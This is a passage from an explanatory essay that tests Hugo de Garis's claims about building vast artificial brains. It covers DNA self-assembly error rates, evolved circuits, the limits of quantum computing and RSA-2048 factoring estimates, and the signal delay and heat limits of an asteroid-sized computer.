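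With two-by-two blocks, the error rate falls to about e^(-2G), so the growth speed is proportional to the error rate instead of its square. A flawless square ten times as wide then takes 1,000 times as long to grow instead of 100,000. However, the same pattern needs a structure twice as wide.

In theory, larger blocks can reduce errors almost without slowing growth, especially in a version by Ho-Lin Chen and Ashish Goel whose blocks fill in a fixed order. Experiments have been less encouraging. Evans and Winfree report that partial two-by-two proofreading cut errors by a factor of 10 to 50. Rebecca Schulman and colleagues compared four levels of proofreading and found that each extra level cut errors by a factor of only 2.5 to 5, while the theory predicted about 140. They blamed structures that started growing in the wrong way and loose pieces that joined together.

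Even with two-by-two proofreading, a flawless Avogadro machine would grow too slowly to be practical. Reducing the error rate from 0.03 per cent to 10^-24 would slow growth by a factor of about 3 x 10^20, so a step that now takes a second would take ten trillion years.

### Tiles that compute as they grow

The best demonstration that growth can follow a program comes from *Diverse and robust molecular algorithms using reprogrammable DNA self-assembly* (Woods, Doty and colleagues, 2019). The team designed 355 kinds of tile, each a single DNA strand of 42 bases, or about 1,300 atoms. An experimenter can program any of some 18 trillion circuits that work on six bits by choosing about 100 of these tiles.

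The tiles grow into a tube from a seed that holds the six input bits. Each new layer of the tube applies the circuit to the previous layer's bits. In the sorting circuit, for example, tiles swap neighbouring bits that are out of order, and after three layers all the 1s are at the top. The team cooled the mixture from 90 °C to just under 51 °C and held it there for at least a day. They then cut the tubes open, attached a protein to the tiles that represent 1, and read the pattern with a fine probe.

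They tested 21 circuits, including ones that counted to 63, recognised multiples of three and checked whether the number of 1s was odd. Every circuit worked on the first try. On average, 61 per cent of the seeds grew tubes, and the team counted 1,419 errors in about 4.6 million attached tiles, or 0.03 per cent. In one sorting tube, a wrong tile introduced an extra 1, which the later layers sorted to the top with the others.

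This supports de Garis's claim about programmed growth, but a tube is more like a printed record of a calculation than a computer, because each layer computes only once, when it forms. Winfree cautions against expecting DNA computers to replace silicon chips, according to the Kavli Foundation's *Computer Scientists Create Reprogrammable Molecular Computing System*. *Counting, Computing, and Pattern Recognition with Self-Assembling Non-Reciprocal DNA Tiles* (2025) describes a system whose tiles can move between assembled structures, which would let the same material compute repeatedly.

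### The largest DNA structures

Most researchers who build structures from DNA use DNA origami, a method Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006. They mix one long strand, usually the 7,249-base genome of a virus, with more than 200 short "staple" strands. Each staple binds to two or more distant places on the long strand and pulls them together, until the strand folds into the planned shape, which contains about half a million atoms.

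Origami is more reliable than programmed tile growth because each staple has one correct place, and a mistake with one staple does not change where the others belong. But a larger object therefore needs more kinds of staple and a longer main strand. *Bioproduction of ∼10 knt single-stranded DNA for constructing large DNA origami structures* reports a triangle with sides of 148 nanometres, folded from a strand of 10,563 bases. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* explains that much longer strands cost more and tend to stick to themselves.

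Researchers therefore join many pieces of DNA origami together. Weck and Heuer-Jungemann (2025), in *Fully addressable designer superstructures assembled from one single modular DNA origami*, designed one piece that they can make in more than 50,000 versions, which reduces the cost of large structures. Boettner describes new software for designing structures about a micrometre across that assemble from crossed slats.

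*Universal 3D nanoscale assembly with DNA polycubes* (Diep, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a construction kit of DNA cubes. The team's software finds the smallest set of cubes that will build a desired shape, avoids cubes likely to bind in the wrong place, and simulates the result before anyone makes it. *DNA“积木”搭出复杂三维纳米结构，可在溶液中按照预设规则自行组装* ("DNA 'building blocks' form complex three-dimensional nanostructures"; Zhang, 2026) reports that one structure contained about 400 cubes and was more than 500 nanometres across. The team calls it the largest three-dimensional DNA structure that is not a crystal. It has about the same mass as two billion hydrogen atoms, which corresponds to some 200 million atoms of DNA. An Avogadro machine would have about 5 x 10^15 times as many atoms.

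The team also replaced cubes in a finished structure, which changed the position of a model robot's arms, legs and head. The model cannot do any work, but the experiment shows that builders can alter a structure after it has formed.

### Putting DNA structures on chips

DNA does not make a good transistor, so engineers mostly want to use it as a frame for better components. Diep and colleagues attached carbon nanotubes, which can conduct electricity, to a DNA frame and made them meet at three-dimensional junctions. Zhang notes that these junctions are not yet complete electronic devices.

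Connecting such structures to ordinary wires is difficult. *Programmable self-assembly for scalable molecular electronic architectures* (2025) describes single-molecule transistors in which DNA holds the molecule between two pieces of gold. The structures land at random places on a silicon wafer, so the team has to find each one and draw metal contacts to it with an electron beam. The number of wires in the measuring equipment limits a one-centimetre chip to 16 of these transistors. The team also has to keep the wafer at room temperature or below to protect the DNA.

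Other researchers control where the DNA lands. In *Deterministic and Scalable Quantum Light Generation in DNA Origami-Programmed Organic Molecule-MoS2 Monolayer* (2025), an electron beam marks triangular patches on a chip, and triangles of DNA origami settle on them within an hour. The origami positions molecules that create tiny light sources in a sheet of molybdenum disulfide placed over them. *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum* (2026) says researchers still need to show that large numbers of such structures perform alike and to compare them with parts made by ordinary chip-making methods.

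Chip makers have for years studied a simpler kind of self-assembly that uses block copolymers, which are chains of two different plastics joined end to end. The plastics repel each other but cannot separate completely, so a thin film of them forms regular stripes or dots, often 10 to 40 nanometres apart. Engineers print a coarse guide pattern, and the film fills in finer lines between the guides. The film can improve a pattern but adds little information, since the chains determine only the spacing. A single misplaced line can also ruin a circuit.

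### Circuits produced by evolution

Evolution can find useful molecules. Chemists often start with more than a trillion random strands of DNA or RNA, keep the ones that stick to a chosen target, copy them and repeat. This is close to de Garis's breeding cycle. The chemists' method works because one simple test sorts all the strands at once.

*How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly* (2026) argues that the chance of finding assembly rules for a structure should fall exponentially with the structure's complexity. If each extra bit of complexity halves the chance, random rules would produce a structure with 100 bits of complexity about once in 10^30 tries. Evolution can do far better than random guessing, but only if partly successful designs score higher than useless ones.

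*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) showed how well this can work in electronics. Thompson used a chip that a computer can rewire by sending it a string of bits. The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone, using 100 logic cells and no clock. This is hard because each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones vary.

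Thompson started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. He loaded each one into the chip, played it ten bursts of sound and scored how differently it responded to the two tones. Strings with higher scores had more offspring, made by combining and mutating their parents' bits. The output of the best of the first 50 circuits didn't depend on the input at all. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit distinguished the two tones perfectly. The whole run of 5,000 generations tested about 250,000 circuits out of 10^542 possible ones.

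The circuit used the chip in ways no engineer would have planned. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered, and some of those had no connecting path to the output. When Thompson disabled one of these unconnected cells, the circuit almost stopped working. He suspected such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked perfectly across the 10 °C range to which it had been exposed, but became unreliable when Thompson warmed it with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, although another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. He proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and selecting only designs that worked on all of them.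 An evolved part for an Avogadro machine would need such tests even more, because it would have to work in vast numbers of slightly different copies.

De Garis's machine tested tens of thousands of candidate circuits in a few seconds, whereas Thompson needed five seconds for each. By early 2001, de Garis's team was evolving single circuits, mainly to recognise patterns. One circuit detected whether a line was moving up or down. But some circuits did not evolve as he wanted, or at all, and he calls the work "a black art" because no theory explains how to improve the results.

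Even his planned brain would not have evolved as a whole. Engineers were to write a separate test for each of its 64,000 circuits and then connect the circuits by hand. At ten tests a day, writing the tests alone would take more than 17 years.

### Why testing becomes expensive

Thompson's 250,000 tests of five seconds each add up to two weeks, which was nearly all the time his experiment took. Testing a more capable machine takes longer. Woods and colleagues could check one of their circuits on all 64 possible inputs because it had only six input bits. A circuit with 64 input bits has 1.8 x 10^19 possible inputs, and checking a billion of them every second would take almost 600 years. Engineers therefore have to test a sample, and evolution may produce a circuit that passes those tests but fails on other inputs.

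Intelligence is especially slow to test. Suppose an artificial brain needs a day to show how well it learns. Testing 250,000 brains one at a time would take nearly 700 years. Testing each generation of 50 in parallel would cut this to 14 years, but extra equipment could not shorten it further unless the brains ran faster or evolution needed fewer generations. De Garis expects later artilects to run their own evolution at electronic speeds, which would help with tests that take place inside a computer. It would help much less if the machine had to grow a new body for each test or learn from the physical world.

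The test also has to reward small improvements. Thompson's earlier attempts failed when he measured only whether the output reached the voltage that counts as a 1. He succeeded after switching to the average voltage, which let slightly better circuits score slightly higher. Nobody knows how to write such a test for general intelligence.

### The example of living bodies

De Garis's strongest argument is that a baby already assembles itself from molecules. The example supports all three parts of embryofacture, since a baby also grows by following genetic instructions that evolved.

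Living things also show that the instructions for building an object can be much shorter than a description of it. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, or six billion bits. De Garis puts the number of connections in a brain at 10^15, far too many for the genome to list. Genes instead provide rules for growth, and experience adjusts the connections. An engineer could likewise grow a roughly organised machine and then train it.

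Cells also avoid much of the trade-off between speed and error that limits DNA tiles. A bacterium copies its DNA at up to about 1,000 bases a second, yet makes fewer than one lasting mistake in a billion bases. Its enzymes use energy to check each new base and remove wrong ones. Simple DNA tiles have no such energy supply. Evans and Winfree describe proposals for "active" tiles that change as they attach, but in 2017 this work was at an early stage. The checking would also give off heat, which an Avogadro machine can hardly tolerate.

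Slow growth does not rule out self-assembly either. If a cell and all its descendants divided once a day, there would be about 10^24 cells after 80 days. Supplying material to the inside of a large object is a harder problem, which bodies solve with blood vessels.

The argument supports a machine that stores one bit on every atom much less strongly. Biological parts bind to the right partners because of their shapes and patterns of electric charge, and it takes many atoms to form a distinctive pattern. Each of Woods and colleagues' tiles needs about 1,300 atoms to bind in the right place. A single atom has no distinctive shape, so atoms of the same element are interchangeable. They can assemble into a crystal, which repeats one simple pattern, but not into the varied wiring of a computer.

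Crystals are a better precedent for atomic memory than a baby is, because they put enormous numbers of atoms in the right places. But even the silicon grown for chips typically contains around ten oxygen atoms for every million silicon atoms. The same rate of impurities in an Avogadro machine would leave 10^19 atoms of the wrong kind. A memory could work around that many bad bits with error-correcting codes, but this would be much harder if each atom also had to act as a wire and a logic gate for its neighbours.

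Brains tolerate misplaced atoms because they store each memory in structures made of huge numbers of atoms, and cells constantly replace damaged molecules. Brains are also mostly water, which lets new parts reach their places. A solid block with a bit on every atom has no room for water or repair enzymes. DNA structures can also break when they leave the liquid in which they formed, which is partly why Diep's team had to coat its larger structures with a silica-based material before imaging them.

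De Garis suggests that engineers copy nature's method as closely as they can. They would have a design that evolution has tested for hundreds of millions of years, but a close copy of a brain would also be wet, warm and no faster than the original. To make it trillions of times more capable, engineers would have to replace the materials and processes that allow a brain to grow.

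## Quantum computing and the claim of exponential power

The largest number in de Garis's argument comes from quantum computing. He writes that a quantum computer with N quantum bits, or qubits, can often perform 2^N operations in the time an ordinary computer needs for one. If each of an asteroid's 10^40 atoms were a qubit, the speedup would be 2^(10^40), a number with about 3 x 10^39 digits. He therefore calls his own talk of trillions of trillions of trillions "astronomically TOO SMALL". Quantum computers can be enormously faster than ordinary ones at a few kinds of problem, but they do not deliver the results of 2^N calculations.

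### Three qubits and eight states

Three ordinary bits are always in one of eight states, from 000 to 111. Three qubits can be in a superposition, or combination, of all eight. Each state has an amplitude, a number that can be positive, negative or complex. Measuring the qubits destroys the superposition and gives only one of the eight states. The probability of getting a particular state is the squared magnitude of its amplitude.

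De Garis uses the same example. He argues that an ordinary computer may have to test the eight states one at a time, while a quantum computer needs only one test because it handles them all together. Suppose the right answer is 101, and a circuit can recognise it. The qubits start with an equal amplitude of 1/√8, or about 0.35, for every state. A single run of the circuit does act on all eight states, and it changes the amplitude of 101 to -0.35. But the probability of measuring a state is the square of its amplitude, so the minus sign makes no difference, and a measurement would still give 101 only one time in eight, no better than a random guess.

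Lov Grover's algorithm, published in 1996, makes the mark detectable. After each test, it replaces every amplitude a with 2m - a, where m is the average of all eight. After the first test the average is about 0.27, so the amplitude of 101 rises to 0.88 and the others fall to 0.18. This happens through interference, in which the contributions to the right answer add up and those to the wrong ones partly cancel.

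| Tests | Amplitude of 101 | Amplitude of each other state | Chance of measuring 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 78% |
| 2 | 0.97 | -0.09 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.57 | -0.31 | 33% |

Two tests are nearly enough, and a third makes the result worse.

De Garis is right that the number of amplitudes grows as 2^N. Fully describing 300 qubits would take about 10^90 amplitudes, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But nobody can read the amplitudes. Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that a measurement of N qubits yields at most N bits of information, so an asteroid with 10^40 qubits could return no more data than one with 10^40 ordinary bits.

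A full description of the odds for N tossed coins also takes 2^N numbers, but the coins do not perform 2^N calculations. Amplitudes are more useful than odds because they can cancel. To exploit this, an algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel without knowing in advance which answers are wrong, and researchers have found ways to do this for only some problems.

### Factoring and simulation

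The most famous speed-up is for factoring, or finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number. RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on the difficulty of this problem. In 1994, Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could solve it by finding a repeating pattern.

For example, 15 can be factored using the powers of 7. When divided by 15, they leave the remainders 7, 4, 13 and 1, which repeat every four steps. Half of four is two, and 7² = 49. The numbers on either side of 49, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5, respectively, with 15. A few starting numbers fail, and the computer then tries another.

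For the 617-digit numbers of RSA-2048, a common version of the system, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to write out. A quantum computer calculates the remainders for a superposition of many powers, then cancels the outcomes that do not fit the pattern. It never reveals the individual remainders, but the method works because it needs only the length of the pattern, which is a single property of the whole list.

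*Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) puts this reasoning into a form that a computer can check step by step. It includes a design with about 6,190 perfect qubits that would factor an RSA-2048 number at least 99 per cent of the time, provided the quantum part ran correctly.

Shor's speed-up is often called exponential, but "superpolynomial", the term Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) use in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, is more accurate. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) note in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* that the best ordinary method is subexponential, meaning that its running time grows more slowly than an exponential of the number's length. The size of the speed-up also depends on the best ordinary methods known today, which can improve. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report a US government statement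 that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems now in use, but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat.

Quantum computers should also be good at simulating molecules and materials. These are hard to simulate on an ordinary computer because the number of amplitudes doubles with each added two-state particle. A quantum computer avoids this problem because its qubits have the same kind of amplitudes. A standard example is FeMoco, the cluster of metal atoms that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. According to Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, calculating one of its energies would take 1,459 error-corrected qubits and about a billion reversible gates called Toffoli gates. Theorists believe, however, that finding the lowest energy of an arbitrary quantum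 system is hard even for a quantum computer.

### A search over 2^100 possibilities

Grover's algorithm applies to a much wider range of problems, but it saves less. If a computer has to find one right answer among M possibilities and can only test them, an ordinary machine needs about M/2 tests on average. Grover's algorithm needs about (π/4)√M. For a search over 2^100 possibilities, such as the keys of a 100-bit code:

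ordinary search: 2^100 ÷ 2 ≈ 6.3 x 10^29 tests

Grover's search: (π/4) x 2^50 ≈ 8.8 x 10^14 tests

At a billion tests a second, the ordinary search would take 20 trillion years and Grover's algorithm about ten days. By de Garis's reasoning, however, a single test would be enough.

A real quantum computer would also run its tests far more slowly. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) assumes that the control system takes 10 microseconds to react to a measurement. If each test needed a hundred of these reactions in a row, the search would take about 28,000 years. Adding computers helps less than in an ordinary search, because a million quantum computers sharing the work would finish only a thousand times sooner.

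In 1997, Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved that a quantum algorithm needs on the order of √M tests to search M possibilities for one right answer. They compared a search that has a right answer with one that has none. During each test, the average probability the computer can give to each possibility is 1/M, so a typical amplitude is at most about 1/√M. Making one of these possibilities the right answer changes the computer's state by at most about 2/√M per test. After T tests the change is at most about 2T/√M, which is too small to detect reliably until T is comparable to √M. The theorem applies even to a perfect quantum computer of any size, so no improvement in hardware could reduce the search to a single test.

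Many practical problems, such as finding a timetable without clashes, are NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is easy to check, and that a fast method for any one of these problems would give fast methods for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that quantum computers cannot solve NP-complete problems quickly in every case. The 1997 theorem supports this belief but does not prove it, because it covers only searches in which each test reveals nothing except whether a candidate is a solution. A timetable has structure that a clever algorithm might exploit, as Shor's algorithm exploits the repeating remainders.

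The artificial brain de Garis wants to build would not obviously benefit from any of these algorithms. Updating simulated neurons is mostly ordinary arithmetic, which quantum computers have no general way to speed up.

### Why atomic parts are not enough

De Garis also argues that an artilect "will need to function as a quantum computer" because its parts will be the size of atoms. Quantum mechanics governs such parts, but it also governs the electrons in a phone's transistors, and the phone computes with ordinary bits. The atomic memories from Delft and Alberta store ordinary bits too, since each atom or gap is in one definite place.

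A quantum computer has to maintain coherence, the relationships between the amplitudes of the whole machine. Anything that carries away information about whether a qubit is 0 or 1, such as a stray photon or a vibration in the material, has the same effect as a measurement, even if nobody looks at the result. The amplitudes can then no longer cancel, and the qubits behave like random ordinary bits. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) models an idle qubit on an IBM chip as lasting about 170 microseconds, although a refrigerator keeps the chip near absolute zero.

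Larger machines are more fragile. If an Avogadro machine had 10^24 qubits and each went undisturbed for one second on average, the first disturbance would come after about 10^-24 seconds, a billionth of the time one of its atoms takes to switch.

The parts of a quantum computer must also interact strongly during a gate and hardly at all the rest of the time. Atoms packed into a solid block interact constantly with their neighbours. Designers therefore hold atoms apart in a vacuum or use specially made circuits, and neither approach resembles de Garis's block.

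### How error correction works

Even well-isolated qubits make too many errors for a long calculation. Gidney assumes one error per thousand operations, but factoring an RSA-2048 number takes billions. An ordinary computer can protect a bit by keeping several copies, but quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown superposition, and reading it would destroy it. In the mid-1990s, Shor and Andrew Steane independently got around this by spreading one logical qubit, the protected unit of information, over several physical qubits.

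A simple code uses three physical qubits, with 000 standing for 0 and 111 for 1. The logical qubit can be in any superposition of the two. The computer checks whether the first and second qubits agree, and whether the second and third agree, without measuring any qubit by itself.

| First and second | Second and third | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| agree | agree | no error |
| disagree | agree | the first qubit flipped |
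| disagree | disagree | the second qubit flipped |
| agree | disagree | the third qubit flipped |

The checks locate a single error without revealing whether the logical qubit is 0 or 1, so the superposition survives. They also handle partial errors. If a gate turns a qubit slightly too far, the result is a superposition of "no error" and "flipped", and the check forces it into one or the other. Qubits can also undergo phase flips, which reverse the sign of an amplitude. A complete code has to detect these too, so it needs more qubits, seven in the case of Steane's code.

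The extra qubits and checks can introduce errors of their own. The threshold theorem, which several groups proved in the 1990s, states that larger codes still help if each physical part fails with a probability p below some threshold p_th. For many codes, the error rate of the logical qubit is roughly proportional to

(p / p_th)^((d+1)/2)

Here d is the code's distance, the smallest number of physical errors that can turn one valid encoded state into another without the checks detecting it. If p is a tenth of the threshold, increasing d by two makes logical errors ten times rarer. If p is above the threshold, a larger code makes them more common. The theorem assumes that errors do not affect too many qubits at once.

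In October 2026, the company Quantinuum reported a clear test of this formula on Helios, a computer that uses 98 electrically charged barium atoms as qubits. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) describes storing a logical qubit for 20 rounds of checks, using codes of three sizes.

| Distance | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Runs | Failures | Errors per round |
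|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 5.5 x 10^-4 |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 3.8 x 10^-5 |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 x 10^-6 |

Each increase in distance made errors about 12 times rarer. The figure for the largest code is uncertain because it rests on three failures.

Factoring would require much lower error rates. In the design by Pappalardo and colleagues, 1,433 logical qubits go through a million rounds a second for nearly eight hours, so there are about 4 x 10^13 opportunities for an error. The error rate would have to be about 10^-14 per logical qubit per round. If the twelvefold improvement continued, Quantinuum's code would need about 800 physical qubits for each logical qubit to reach that rate.

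Codes that protect many logical qubits together can be much more compact. Cain and colleagues describe one that stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 physical ones, not counting the equipment for computing with them. Such codes require connections between distant qubits, which are difficult to make on a chip but easier with atoms that lasers can move.

### The machines of 2026

In December 2001, when the best quantum computers had about seven qubits, a team from IBM and Stanford University used seven atomic nuclei in a specially made molecule to factor 15.

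Proctor and colleagues ran the same benchmark on four leading machines in 2026. They increased the number of operations in a random calculation until the result was no longer accurate enough.

| Machine | Physical qubits | Largest successful calculation | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Willow | 105 | 216 operations on 6 qubits | 20 million |
| IBM Boston | 156 | 204 operations on 6 qubits | 310,000 |
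| Quantinuum H2-1 | 56 | 1,320 operations on 12 qubits | 353 |
| Quantinuum Helios | 98 | 1,504 operations on 16 qubits | 303 |

Discarding runs with a detectable kind of error raised Helios's score to 1,824. Proctor and colleagues estimate that factoring an RSA-2048 number needs 2.5 x 10^8 operations on the same scale, more than 100,000 times Helios's score. Google's and IBM's chips are much faster than Quantinuum's machines but less accurate, partly because each of their qubits connects directly only to its neighbours.

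Accepting only the best runs allows longer calculations. Martiel and colleagues performed 73 layers of gates, including 2,336 two-qubit gates, on 64 qubits of the IBM machine, with 12 more qubits to detect errors. They kept only about one run in 2,600. They chose the task because it is hard to simulate, and it has no practical use. Another group had already simulated an earlier version on ordinary processors in about 159 GPU-hours, so Martiel and colleagues changed the layout to defeat that method. They acknowledge that discarding bad runs cannot work indefinitely, because larger calculations leave fewer good ones.

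Not all reported logical qubits correct errors. Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms, but its code only detects errors (Ivezic, 2026, *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*). Quantinuum has corrected errors during computation. In *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026) encoded two logical qubits in 20 physical ones. Random two-qubit operations on them failed about 2.8 times in 10,000, compared with 12 times for unprotected qubits.

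These operations were all Clifford gates, which are relatively easy to protect. But an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any calculation made only of Clifford gates, so a useful quantum computer also needs gates that are harder to protect, such as the Toffoli gate. Proctor and colleagues included one of these harder gates in a test with up to eight logical qubits on Helios. With protection, Helios could run only 40 operations on four logical qubits, far fewer than without it. They chose Steane's seven-qubit code for its simplicity. A larger code should do better but would leave room for fewer logical qubits.

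Experimenters can already trap far more atoms than they can compute with. Cain and colleagues cite an array of 6,100 atoms that kept their coherence well but weren't used for calculations. They also cite error-corrected operations on up to about 500 atoms. Accurate gates need intense laser light, which so far covers only a few hundred atoms at a time. Each gate takes about 200 nanoseconds and the pauses between gates are a thousand times longer, so Cain and colleagues suggest sweeping the laser across other atoms during the pauses.

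### Estimates for breaking RSA-2048

Theorists have reduced the estimated size of a code-breaking quantum computer much faster than engineers have built larger machines. In 2019, Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring an RSA-2048 number would take 20 million physical qubits. By 2025, Gidney had cut the estimate to under a million without assuming better hardware.

Much of the reduction in qubits came from replacing one very large number with many small ones. For example, 99 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 13 and 14 when divided by 17, and no other number below 221 leaves the same pair. A computer can therefore work with remainders for thousands of small primes, one prime at a time, reusing the same few qubits. This requires more gates. Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, reduce the number of gates by looking up the data for several primes together.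 *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) reports further reductions from a search guided by a language model.

Other groups assume different codes or hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) uses codes that pack logical qubits more densely. Pappalardo and colleagues use "cat qubits", superconducting circuits that strongly suppress bit flips and leave mainly phase flips to correct.

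| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | under 100,000 | a month |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 102,000 | 97 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 | under 1 million | 2.7 days |

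Cain and colleagues also describe designs with 11,000 to 14,000 atoms, but these would take years. The figure for cat qubits depends on each one going about 100 years without a bit flip, far longer than anyone has measured. If bit flips came about once an hour, the design would need about 45,000 qubits. All of these figures are calculations for machines that nobody has built.

### Doubts about large quantum computers

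Some scientists doubt that anyone will build a large quantum computer. The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov argued in 2018 that a useful one would have at least 1,000 qubits and therefore about 10^300 continuously varying amplitudes, which engineers could never control. De Garis uses the same exponential growth in amplitudes as evidence of the machine's power. Supporters of quantum computing reply to Dyakonov that engineers control the gates and never have to set individual amplitudes. Small gate errors add up gradually, and error correction removes them during the computation.

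The mathematician Gil Kalai raises the more specific objection that errors in a large quantum computer will tend to affect many qubits together, which would violate an assumption of the threshold theorem. The evidence so far is mixed. Lavasani and colleagues found that errors on Helios were correlated only within the same round of checks or between neighbouring rounds. But in 2024, Google reported that bursts of errors occurred on one of its chips about once an hour. An eight-hour factoring run would have to tolerate several of these bursts.

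Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, has often replied to such doubts that a fundamental obstacle would be more interesting than a working quantum computer, because it would mean physicists had misunderstood quantum mechanics. No experiment has found such an obstacle, though one might still appear in machines larger than today's.

Practical doubts are harder to dismiss. Proctor and colleagues calculate that if machines without error correction kept improving at the rate they have since 2018, they could not attempt useful problems such as factoring an RSA-2048 number until between 2050 and 2070. They expect progress to stall before then, because the error rate of physical qubits limits the length of any calculation without error correction. Error correction could bring the date forward, but it has yet to support a long calculation with the harder gates. Pappalardo and colleagues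 propose an intermediate test, breaking an old form of internet encryption that relies on 512-bit numbers. Ordinary computers can already break it, but a quantum computer would need 208 logical qubits, about five million Toffoli gates in each run, and every component of the RSA-2048 attack.

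## A computer the size of an asteroid

De Garis wants an asteroid-sized computer that stores a bit on every atom, switches in femtoseconds and generates no heat. Even if engineers could make every part, the machine's size would cause problems, because signals take time to cross it and heat can leave only through its surface.

De Garis describes a body "hundreds of kilometers across" that holds 10^40 bits, but these figures do not match. An atom of rock has an average mass of about 4 x 10^-26 kilograms, so 10^40 of them have a mass of

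10^40 x 4 x 10^-26 kg = 4 x 10^14 kg

At the density of ordinary rock, they would make a ball 6.3 kilometres across. An asteroid 200 kilometres across would have about 30,000 times as many atoms. The smaller ball is the fairer test of his argument, because delay and overheating get worse with size.

### Four years of thinking in a picosecond

De Garis reasons that electronic signals travel about a million times as fast as nerve signals, so a machine with human intelligence could finish a four-year PhD, which he counts as 8,000 hours of work, in about 30 seconds. He adds that an asteroid could do it "in picoseconds or less" if the thinking were spread over all its 10^18 brain equivalents. A picosecond is a trillionth of a second.

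Dividing 30 seconds by 10^18 gives 3 x 10^-17 second, which is less time than one of de Garis's atoms takes to switch. Even a picosecond is too short. Light travels 0.3 millimetres in that time, so an answer ready after a picosecond can depend only on the roughly 9 x 10^18 atoms within 0.3 millimetres of it. That is less than a thousandth of the number he allots to one brain.

Light takes 21 microseconds to cross the whole asteroid, or about 2 x 10^10 femtosecond steps. How much this delay matters depends on the task. A neuron takes about a millisecond to respond, so 8,000 hours of thought contain some 3 x 10^10 rounds of signalling, one after another. Suppose that each round has to wait for signals from every part of the simulated brain. With one bit per atom, de Garis's 10^22 bits would fit in a ball 6.3 millimetres wide, which light crosses in 21 picoseconds:

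3 x 10^10 rounds x 21 picoseconds ≈ 0.6 seconds

If the same brain were spread across the asteroid, each round would take 21 microseconds:

3 x 10^10 rounds x 21 microseconds ≈ 7 days

Considering only signal delay, de Garis's 30 seconds is a cautious estimate for a compact brain. But spreading a single train of thought across the asteroid would make it a million times slower.

The asteroid's size would help with work that splits into independent pieces. Its 10^18 brains could each read a different book, check a different proof or study for a different PhD. But someone would then have to compare the results and decide what to try next. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the part of a job that cannot be split limits the gain from extra processors. If 1 per cent of a PhD has to happen in sequence, no number of brains can make it more than 100 times faster. To cut 30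 seconds to one picosecond, the work that cannot be split would have to be less than one part in 30 trillion of the total.

Sandberg measures this problem with a ratio, S, which is roughly the number of steps a part takes while a signal crosses the machine:

S = length ÷ (signal speed x time per step)

Sandberg estimates that S is about 1 for a human brain and 3 for the internet. For de Garis's asteroid it is 2 x 10^10. Sandberg thinks a mind could cope with a high S by working in layers, as people do when their reflexes act before they are aware of them. Small, fast regions would handle most events, and slower processes would coordinate the regions. A mind that thought only at human speed could be 30,000 kilometres across before delays slowed it down.

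### How much heat the surface can lose

In space, the asteroid can lose heat only by radiating it. At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, each square metre of a perfectly radiating surface gives off 459 watts, so the whole surface gives off

π x (6,300 m)^2 x 459 watts ≈ 6 x 10^10 watts

That is roughly the output of 60 large power stations. At the Landauer limit, it would allow 2 x 10^31 bit erasures a second, enough to erase each bit once every 16 years. If every atom switched each femtosecond, the asteroid would make 10^55 switches a second, and each could release at most 6 x 10^-45 joule. The limit per switch for an Avogadro machine giving off one kilowatt is more than a hundred million times higher.

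The heat also has to reach the surface. The asteroid would produce less than half a watt per cubic metre, about 3,000 times less than a human body, but the heat would have to travel up to three kilometres. If it moved only by conduction through ordinary rock, the centre would have to be more than 200,000 degrees hotter than the surface. Solid diamond, one of the best conductors of heat, would reduce the difference to about 360 degrees. A real machine would need coolant pipes, which take up space and need pumps.

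These limits still allow an enormous amount of computation. The asteroid could power three billion human brains at 20 watts each. Circuits that erased one bit per operation at the Landauer limit could match two million billion (2 x 10^15) brains, using de Garis's figure of 10^16 bits a second for each brain. Computing much faster than that would require reversible logic.

### Running slowly

Earley (2020), in *Engines of Parsimony*, explains why even a reversible computer must release some heat. One famous design for a heatless computer uses perfectly hard billiard balls that bounce off one another on a frictionless table. Charles Bennett calculated that the changing gravity of turbulent gas in nearby stars would randomise the balls' paths within a few hundred collisions. Correcting the paths would release heat. Superconductors avoid some disturbances because many of their particles share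 the lowest energy state. But a system must leave that state to compute, because it doesn't change while it stays there, and leaving makes it vulnerable to those disturbances again.

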